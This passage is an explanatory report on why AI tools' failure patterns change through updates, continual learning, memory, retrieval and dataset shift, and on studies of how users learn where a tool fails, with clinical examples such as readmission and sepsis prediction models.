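# Predictability of Failures in Continually Learning AI Systems, and What It Means for Monitoring

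## What it means for an AI system to be fixed, updated or continually learning

An AI system that learns from data often makes mistakes on the same kinds of cases. People who work with the system can learn where it tends to fail and check its output there. This is easiest when the system stays the same, but developers replace many systems with newer versions, and a few systems keep learning from the data they process in use. Any such change may remove old errors and introduce new ones, possibly in cases that users had stopped checking.

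*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital after discharge. The predictions help her decide whom to enrol in a costly support programme that makes readmission less likely. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year of using it she has a clear idea of its strengths and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor does not know about the new errors, she may now make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

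The case is hypothetical, although real tools for reducing readmissions inspired it. A better model could do harm here, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the old version makes 50 errors and the new one makes 20. The doctor knew the old version's weaknesses well enough to catch 40 of its errors, so 10 got past her. If all 20 of the new version's errors fall on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, then all 20 get past her and twice as many patients get the wrong decision as before.

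A *failure mode* is a kind of case on which a system errs repeatedly and for a common reason, as the new predictor did with elderly patients. A *blind spot* is a failure mode that users or developers do not know about, and the doctor did not know about this one. Her *mental model* is her view of when she can trust the system. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function *m* that labels each input *x* true or false, according to whether she trusts the system to get *x* right. A good mental model matches the *error boundary*, which is the line, in terms of input features such as a patient's age, between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong. The update moved the error boundary, but her mental model stayed the same. Systems that never change also have blind spots, but an update can create one in an area the user had already checked and found sound.

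### Parameters, training and release

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (A hospital's readmission predictor may be a much simpler statistical formula, but it has parameters too.) The weights start random. During training, a program runs examples through the network and shifts the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic account of the field, defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

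Developers of language models then train the model further, often using human ratings of its answers, to make it behave appropriately. Once they release it, its weights stop changing, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not alter them. According to Transformer, this is fortunate given present techniques, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually erode its original training.

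A *locked model* is one whose parameters do not change during use, so it processes the same input the same way every time. A locked classifier therefore usually gives the same answer to the same input. A locked chatbot may still word its replies differently, because the software that runs it commonly picks among likely words at random, but the probabilities behind the choice stay the same.

Even if a model is locked, its performance can fall because of *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data it was developed on and the data it is used on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this can happen in a hospital. The hospital may replace its records software, so that the same facts about a patient arrive in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poorer district and bring a different mix of diseases. Or a celebrity may announce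 a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to come in to be examined for it. The usual remedy is to train the model further, or retrain it, on newer data.

*Continual learning* means changing a model's parameters step by step from new data while trying to keep what it learned before. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, a chapter for practitioners, similarly defines it as acquiring new capabilities while "preserving useful earlier behavior". Preserving earlier behavior is harder because a neural network spreads what it has learned across its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is no less of a problem in large language models.

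*Live learning* is continual learning from the system's own deployment, with no separate release step that people review. A developer who trains a model further every three months and has staff test the result before customers get it practises continual learning but not live learning. The difference matters to the doctor in the example because someone could in principle warn her of a release.

### Three updating regimes

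Following earlier literature, Hatherley divides updating practices into three regimes. They differ in how often the model changes, how closely people monitor it and where the new training data come from.

| | Conventional | Dynamic | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model changes | Infrequently | Regularly | Regularly |
| Monitoring of performance | Ad hoc | Continuous | Continuous |
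| Collection of new data | Ad hoc | Ad hoc | Ongoing |

Under *conventional* updating, the readmission predictor would stay unchanged until a doctor complained or an occasional audit found a problem. The developer would then collect recent patient records, retrain the model and install the new version. Under *dynamic* updating, software would constantly monitor the predictor's accuracy and check for drift in the data and bias against groups of patients. People would still assemble training data as needed, and each update would still be a separate operation. Under *continuous* updating, the hospital would routinely record outcomes and feed them back into the model without interruption, both to improve it and to keep it from getting worse. Hatherley remarks that continuous updating may make it harder to distinguish medical practice from medical research.

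The second and third regimes both update regularly, but only the third, continuous updating, has a closed loop in which use of the model produces data that is then used to update it. Continuous updating is not quite the same as live learning. A hospital could run such a loop and still require a person to approve each new set of parameters. The system would then be continuous in Hatherley's sense but would still have releases. Without the approval step, it would be live learning.

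All three regimes lead a system to answer some inputs differently than it did before. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and receives two different diagnoses. He calls this change over time *diachronic evolution*. Copies of one system can also come to differ from each other, which he calls *synchronic variation*. For example, the doctor might move to a second hospital that uses the same product, enter the same findings and get a different answer, because each hospital has updated its copy on its own patients. Synchronic variation requires the copies to be updated separately, but it can arise even when both hospitals use identical data, if the copies are trained on the data in a different order. A doctor who works at both hospitals would need two mental models for one product, and the newer or more local answer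 is not necessarily the correct one.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Much of what looks like learning in a language model happens without any change to its weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's job or diet is usually looking the fact up in a separate store of notes and reading it along with the question. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software similarly searches a document collection or the web and places what it finds in the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. Operators can also rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or connect the model to new tools, such as a calculator or a booking system.

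Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique, is a borderline case because it adds a small set of new trainable weights to a frozen base model. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook. The base model stays intact, but training has changed the combined model's parameters, so for predicting errors LoRA belongs with the weight changes.

Any of these changes can change how a system fails, even if it leaves the weights untouched. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging whole deployments instead of single models, describes how an answer may depend on retrieved documents, stored memories, tool calls, the rule that picks which model handles the request, and the model's version. A fluent answer may therefore be wrong because a document was out of date, the system fetched the wrong memory, or the request went to a model that was too weak. One example is a question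 about a supplier's return policy, which changes often. Retrieving the policy works better than relying on the weights, but the answer is then only as current as the retrieved document.

A system can lose earlier gains even when only its prompt is updated. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) sorts updates by whether they alter the context, the parameters or an external memory, and compares them in a common test. In the experiment, an open language model with 8 billion parameters was adapted to three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. One method, GEPA, leaves the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the prompt, scoring the variants on a small sample of questions and keeping the best ones. Accuracy on the finance questions rose by almost 40% while GEPA worked on them, but fell nearly to its starting level when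 GEPA went on to adapt the same prompt to biology. A second method, ACE, which adds and drops entries in a written playbook, was slightly steadier but also lost its gains at that point.

The study tested one fairly small model on tasks with no surface structure in common, so a modest edit to a prompt may do far less damage. Still, the result shows that frozen weights don't guarantee stable failures. "Locked" describes the model, but users deal with the whole system around it. Two people who use the same locked chatbot, each with a personal memory, may meet different errors on the same day.

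Changes outside the weights are easier to track. An operator can read a document or prompt, keep dated versions and restore an old one. Abbas and colleagues value retrieval partly for this reason, but warn that citing a stale or tampered document only makes a wrong answer look better supported. An operator can also restore old weights, but can't tell from reading the new ones which cases the model handles differently.

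The two kinds of change also interact. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by Engram, which sells memory for AI systems, describes models that were given a fixed set of notes and then trained to use them. Engram reports that accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its benchmarks, although the notes stayed the same. If those figures are right, someone who checked only the notes could not have known how the system would perform.

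### Deployed systems in late 2026

Developers of the leading language models still freeze the weights at release. A 2026 opinion column in Mint argues that safety testing relies on this, because it takes place before release and assumes the model will stay the same. If the weights kept changing, test results would apply only to the day of the test. The columnist expects laboratories to sell continually learning models before long, but as of early December 2026 no large laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose language model that updates its weights in use. Authorised medical devices are also mostly locked between versions.

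In the meantime, vendors mostly offer memory. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, mentions that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Start-ups that sell to businesses say their customers find this insufficient. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that staff must repeatedly guide the reasoning models their firms use, as if the models were new employees. Devotion adds a second model that learns how an organisation works and refines each prompt before it reaches the large model, whose weights do not change. Because the product includes a part that learns, a user who knew only that the large model was frozen would overestimate how stable the product is.

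Some products update their weights using data from use. Transformer describes social media feeds, which adjust to users' interests in real time, as "kind of" an existing example of AI that learns continuously. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model on users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours. The start-up Trajectory has opened a more general service to the public, according to Inc. Russia. Customers connect an open model to their working applications, and the platform collects data on the model's performance and retrains it automatically. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to train models in contract analysis and company valuation. Trajectory's founders insist that people keep control of the training, so whether a given installation counts as live learning depends on what those people review.

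The label "continual learning" does not settle that question either. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a continual learning feature that adapts models to changing production conditions, from MVTec, a maker of industrial image-recognition software. A feature like this could learn by itself on the factory floor or retrain only when an operator starts it, and the difference would matter to the inspectors who rely on it.

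Research has moved closer to general models that keep learning from new information. On 27 October 2026 two scientists at Google Research presented a method with a "sleep" phase, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep it takes no input. The method moves the new information into previously dormant parts of the network, to avoid overwriting older knowledge, and then trains the model on examples it generated itself. In a test on successive translation tasks, the model lost almost nothing of the earlier languages. People set the training rules, and the method is not yet a product. According to the article, if Google did adopt it, the model's knowledge would change on a cycle that nobody outside the company could see.

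*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which researchers at six American universities let an open model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. They also gave it graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in that series, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would in a system that kept learning. The researchers want a person to approve every model made in this way.

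## How users learn where a fixed model fails

The doctor in the readmission example learned from experience that she could trust the tool on elderly patients. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe this kind of learning as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives, such as a patient about to go home, and the AI system recommends an action. The user considers both and accepts or overrides the recommendation. She then gets feedback as a reward that depends on whether her decision was right and how much time and effort it took. Over many cycles, she learns from this feedback which recommendations to accept, and so forms her mental model *m*. While the model stays locked and the cases stay similar, the error boundary does not move, so what she has learned remains useful.

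A user can build a mental model only from information she has. Bansal and colleagues therefore define *m* on *x′*, the features available to the person, which may differ from the features the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication, although the records omit it, while the system may use trends in laboratory results that she has not looked at. If the system's errors depend on one of those trends, it can be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her, so its errors seem random to her.

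### The CAJA game

To isolate this learning, the researchers built CAJA, a web game in which players decide whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes on an assembly line are defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer for each object. The player can accept it or click a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Because the game generates the true answers at random, players cannot learn to recognise defective objects themselves, only which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as all the small circles.

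Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. In their companion paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues start Marvin at 80% accuracy. Always accepting then earns zero on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as always computing. A player who knew exactly where Marvin fails would accept only the 80 correct recommendations in every hundred and earn $3.20. The score is therefore a fair measure of how well a player has learned the error boundary.

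Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a general rule for when a rational user should accept. Let a correct decision be worth 1, a wrong one cost *β*, and doing the task oneself cost *λ* in effort. Let *p* be the chance that the system is right, and *a* the chance that the user would be right alone. Accepting is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*β* on average, and doing the task oneself is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*. Accepting is at least as good when

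*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

In CAJA, counted in units of 4 cents, *β* is 4, *λ* is 1 and *a* is 1, so the threshold is 0.8. A player only needs to know whether Marvin is right about small circles more than 80% of the time, not exactly how often it fails on them. The threshold rises with the cost of mistakes and falls with the cost of effort.

### Which errors players could learn

For each version of the game in *Beyond Accuracy*, the researchers hired 25 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On average, the players' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. One player's record shows that this improvement can be uneven. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. After one costly mistake, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles, but she kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She learned to override those too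 after several losses, then made another mistake on a red one. After that, she finally worked out that colour was irrelevant and played perfectly from then on. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

Her first rule was too narrow, or *over-fitted*, because it missed some of the cases where Marvin failed. A mental model can also be too broad, or *over-generalised*. A player who distrusted Marvin on all small shapes would have lost no money on small squares, but she would have worked out for herself some answers that Marvin already had right.

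The form of the error boundary affected how well players did. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more visible features, since players had more possible patterns to consider. For a given number of visible features, though, players scored higher when the single combination included more features, so a longer description of a failure mode is not always harder to work with. Bansal and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the errors becoming more specific.

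Randomness hurt players' performance more. In the version without randomness, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the pattern and on no others. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the pattern, players still improved over time, although the 70% version had more rounds in which fewer than half of them trusted Marvin when it was right. In the hardest version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share of players who chose the best action stayed close to half throughout.

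The payoffs help explain this. With 15% errors outside the pattern, accepting an ordinary object earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, down from 4. Even a player with a perfect mental model loses 16 cents on about one ordinary object in seven, and she may well take the loss as a sign that her model is wrong.

These results probably overstate slightly how well the players learned. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who clicked without trying, but some of those dropped may have tried hard and failed to learn. The comparisons between versions are more reliable, and they imply that two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer the model whose errors follow a simple and regular pattern, even if it is slightly less accurate.

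Training a model for that purpose has had mixed results. In the 2020 paper, Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the benefit to a simulated user who follows the acceptance rule above and treats the model's stated confidence as accurate. On data about deaths in hospital, a simple model trained this way was 0.4 percentage points less accurate, but the team's expected benefit rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But when the researchers scored the actual decisions, the benefit fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They did not test the models with people.

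### Working around a known failure

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, studied a richer game, a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants commanded marines against waves of enemies and could choose when to use an AI helper. The researchers had planted failures that made the helper do badly in about a third of the waves. In certain situations, its marines stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

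Participants played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after a system called CAMEL had explained its actions. The explanations improved participants' mental models of the helper and their scores, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. Players who understood what triggered a failure could switch the helper off, but they also often used their own marines to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the situation in which the helper failed never arose.

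CAJA players, by contrast, had learned from feedback alone. The difficulty of the patterns may explain the difference, since few people would think to check during a battle whether they have an odd number of marines. An experimenter also led the StarCraft players through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on what they meant. The StarCraft study is therefore good evidence that people can use a description of a model's failures when they are given one, but much weaker evidence that they can work out the pattern unaided.

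Druce and colleagues recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in StarCraft II, who were used to commercial game AI that rarely fails badly. After the AI helper failed a few times, some of them called it terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation of a failure but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many credited the helper with feelings or tactics, with comments such as it was "scared of the big enemies", when it was following a simple rule like attacking the nearest enemy.

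*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, a large online study, found that people who won more often with an AI partner estimated its abilities more accurately. This correlation doesn't show that better estimates led to more wins, since skilled players may also be better observers.

### Finding failures and teaching them to users

Developers can look for failure modes before users run into them. *Slice discovery* algorithms search labelled test cases for groups of similar cases, called slices, on which the model often errs. A common method for images turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. It then clusters the pictures based on both their embeddings and the model's errors. A person still has to describe what the pictures in each cluster have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

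In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can identify where a model fails, using a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They showed 15 participants 40 slices from two leading algorithms, with random collections of the model's errors for comparison. Participants described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers checked each description against other photographs that matched it. Participants were right more often with the algorithms' slices than with random errors, though by no means always.

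The slices could also mislead users. The number of pictures in a slice that matched a participant's description did not predict whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. A slice might contain only snowy stop signs that the model had missed, even though the model detected most other stop signs in snow. A company that acted on such a slice could waste money collecting snowy photographs.

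Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, instead grouped medical imaging errors by how the model's parameters would have to change to correct them, as indicated by each error's gradient. One of their models located catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts. The method picked out a rare failure that experts already knew to be important, in which the model missed catheters close to the ultrasound probe, where the image is noisy. By the study's own measures, the grouping was also slightly better than one based on clinicians' labels.

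Those measures give high scores to groups that a developer can repair together, and Henn and colleagues suggest that some of these groups may not be obvious to the human eye. Although a developer could still fix such a group, a user could not learn to avoid it, because *m* has to use features she can recognise.

Developers can also ask users to report failures. Pooled reports could reveal a pattern too rare for any one user to notice, but they leave out errors that nobody recognised.

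Once developers understand a failure mode, they can tell users about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes short "behavior descriptions" that state how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. Another approach, onboarding, has users practise before they start. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants made predictions on examples that an algorithm had chosen to show them when to rely on the AI. After this training, about half of them had correctly worked out where the AI failed, and those people performed better afterwards.

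*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same research group, gave people the pattern in writing. The researchers first recorded how 25 participants worked with and without an AI system that looks for traffic lights in blurred road images. An algorithm then found groups of images on which people relied on the system too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. New participants learned these descriptions as rules during onboarding. The experiment had 50 people per condition, each judging 20 images.

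| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic light task, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). It also made the person and AI together more accurate than either alone, which was rare in earlier studies. Accuracy was 80.4% with an onboarding method that used groups from an existing slice discovery algorithm, not significantly better than with no onboarding.

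On the multiple-choice questions, where the AI was GPT-3.5, onboarding made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this is because the model was so much better than the participants that relying on it was usually right, and because its explanations often indicated uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful. Onboarding seems most useful when the person and the system are about equally good but fail on different cases. Its lessons also describe one version of a model, so they may be wrong for the next.

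### Rare failures and poor feedback

Most deployed tools are harder to learn than Marvin. If Marvin failed on a fifth of the objects, the player who worked out the small-circle pattern met about nine failures in her first 45 rounds. If a readmission tool instead failed on a type of patient that makes up one in 500, a doctor would have to see about 4,500 patients to meet nine such failures, and then notice what they had in common. A run of successes is also weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that fails on 3% of elderly patients will get 100 of them right in a row about one time in twenty.

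The doctor also gets worse feedback than a player does. When her tool predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, she has to wait up to 30 days to see what happens. If she enrols the patient in the support programme and he stays well, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared people's estimates of an AI's performance with and without feedback. They had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. A third of them never learned the true scores. On average, this group estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did, but that another person scored only 0.8 points higher.

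Participants who learned the scores corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. They noticed the AI was better at some topics than others, but their estimates for each topic stayed too close to its overall average. This is a serious problem for predicting failures, because a blind spot is where the AI performs below its average. These participants had prompt, complete feedback on just four clearly labelled topics, and most users get far less feedback than that.

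Such high expectations can feed *automation bias*, the tendency to favor a machine's advice over one's own judgement. The bias also makes it harder to learn where the system fails, because users who accept advice without checking it may never find out that it was wrong. People can also trust a system too little. In the traffic-light experiment, participants without onboarding chose the AI's answer for only 16.5% of images, although the AI was about as accurate as they were. Some of the StarCraft players gave up on their helper after a few failures. In both examples, people misjudged the system as a whole, when they needed to know which cases to check.

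### Language models and human ideas of difficulty

People naturally expect a system to fail on tasks they find hard themselves. Language models often have not matched this expectation. For example, they have summarised huge amounts of text well but miscounted the letters in a common word. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities the *jagged frontier*.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The more they expected it to succeed, the more it made sense to bid.

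People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of errors seemed to matter more to participants than whether the diagrams were easy or hard. The main analysis compared average bids, so it does not show whether people learned which diagrams the tool got wrong.

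Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool can be very unlike a person and still be easy to predict. A calculator can't hold a conversation, but people know what it can do. On this view, jaggedness matters mainly when users cannot see the pattern, which fits the CAJA finding that regular errors are easier to learn than scattered ones. The CAJA experiment used one narrow task and put the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters, tax questions and programming sees far less order. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human factors paper, points out that few studies have varied the pattern of errors directly.

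### From players to clinicians

None of these experiments shows that clinicians learn where a tool fails in everyday practice. The participants were mostly online workers and gamers. Henn and colleagues had clinicians label images, but did not test whether the clinicians could use the failure groups to decide when to trust the model.

The results could understate or overstate how well users learn where a real tool fails. By design, CAJA players had no expertise with which to judge an object for themselves. A doctor may recognise an absurd recommendation the first time she sees it, without having to learn the error boundary from her losses. She also has months with a tool, while players had minutes. But her feedback is slower, the worst failures may be rare, and she lacks the 4-cent payments that gave players a reason to concentrate on the tool's mistakes.

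A direct test would track which recommendations clinicians override as they use a locked tool over time. If they were learning where the tool fails, a growing share of their overrides would be on cases it gets wrong. An increase in overrides alone would not show this, since the clinicians could have come to distrust the tool on all cases.

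## Why an unchanged model can still fail in new places

Dataset shift is the main reason to doubt that a locked model is predictable. Even if nobody changes the doctor's readmission tool, a change in the mix of patients she sees can make it fail where it used to be right.

Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that a locked model's answer is wrong for cases with input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of cases with that input. The overall error rate is then the sum, over all inputs, of

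*p*(*x*) × *e*(*x*).

Locking the model does not hold either factor constant. The share *p*(*x*) depends on who comes to the hospital. The chance *e*(*x*) depends on both the model's answer, which is fixed, and what happens to patients with that input, which can change. The maker of a locked tool can promise that it will process an input as it did last year, but this is a much weaker promise than that it will fail as often and on the same patients.

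### Three ways for errors to move

*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of shift: in the inputs, *p*(*x*); in how common each outcome is, *p*(*y*); and in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as *p*(*y*|*x*), the chance of outcome *y* given input *x*.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the inputs of a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, its users had to switch it off because it could not adapt to the change in patient demographics. Such episodes seldom change only the inputs, since a new virus also changes what a fever indicates. But if only the inputs change, *e*(*x*) stays the same for every input, and so does the error boundary. A doctor's mental model can then be correct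 and still not protect her from the tool's errors, because more of her patients fall in a region where she has never seen the tool used.

The drop in accuracy can be large. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 contest in which the best algorithm for classifying skin lesions had a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images. This fell to 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety seen in clinics, and diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard to classify.

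A change in the mix of outcomes works differently, because it can make alarms less reliable without increasing the total number of errors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sepsis alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If the share falls to 2%, the same alert produces 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Total errors, including missed cases, fall from 110 to 102. But a nurse who had learned that nearly half the alarms were real would now find that only one in seven was.

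The relation between patients' findings and their outcomes can also change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that was trained before vaccines existed and predicts which COVID-19 patients will die. Once most people had been vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk, because patients with the same findings were now more likely to survive. The error boundary moves even though the parameters stay the same, so what users learned about the model becomes wrong, much as it would after an update.

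Users may be unable to see a shift. If a laboratory starts returning results a few hours later than before, the tool has to make its prediction without them, even though the patient looks the same to the doctor.

### Models that age at different speeds

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how often models get worse on datasets without sudden jumps in the quantity to be predicted. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on patient waiting times, flight delays, weather and share prices, making 128 pairs, and kept only those that predicted well at the start. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data, left it unchanged for a random period, and divided its squared error at the end by its error just after training.

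Performance still declined in 91% of the pairs. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its errors shot up, although a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other pairs, the typical error barely grew but the gap between good and bad results widened, so the average error would have hidden the problem. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even where the original data had no visible seasonal pattern.

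An unchanged model cannot keep getting worse at its task unless something about the cases changes, so Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is separate from change in the data goes too far if taken literally. Their comparison does show that the same change can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, so someone who watches only the data cannot tell which models are about to fail. The experiment included no diagnostic tools, and it measured the size of errors, not which kinds of cases they occurred in.

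### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

Installing a locked model at another hospital also exposes it to new cases. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on data from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

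The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a records system used by hundreds of US hospitals, is a prominent case. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its predictions against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

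Some of the gap may come from how the two sides measured performance, and not only from dataset shift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis is not wrong but defines the start of sepsis differently, based on billing codes.

A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. This gap, for the same model on the same patients, is wider than many reported declines at new sites.

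A model's performance can differ between hospitals even within a single evaluation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the model's second version, along with many false alarms. It advises each institution to test the model on its own patients. A doctor who moved between two of these health systems could get the same score for the same inputs and still have to relearn how much to trust it.

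### Small changes in hospital routine

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) investigated which changes in data harm a model's performance. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They split the records by hospital type, patient group or date, looked for shifts with a statistical test that doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes, and measured how the model's performance changed.

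Few doctors would have guessed some of the harmful changes, because the tests involved seem unrelated to the diseases of the patients affected. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the researchers detected no shift. Another hospital ordered fewer tests for BNP, which doctors measure mainly when they suspect heart failure. That shift was associated with a fall in the mortality model's AUC of 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and 0.23 for those with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. A drop in tests for D-dimer, used to look for blood clots, was associated with a fall of 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases.

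The figures for single diagnosis groups are based on fewer patients than the overall results, and the deployment was simulated on past records. In that simulation, updating the model whenever the test detected a shift worked better during the pandemic than leaving it locked. Subasri and colleagues report a gain of 0.44 in AUC. The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe because even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

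*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four tools in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Their parameters, input definitions and decision thresholds stayed the same. Because AUC only measures how well a tool ranks patients, the study also measured *calibration*, which is good if, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower slope means that the estimates are too extreme, with high risks typically overestimated and low risks underestimated.

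| Tool | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
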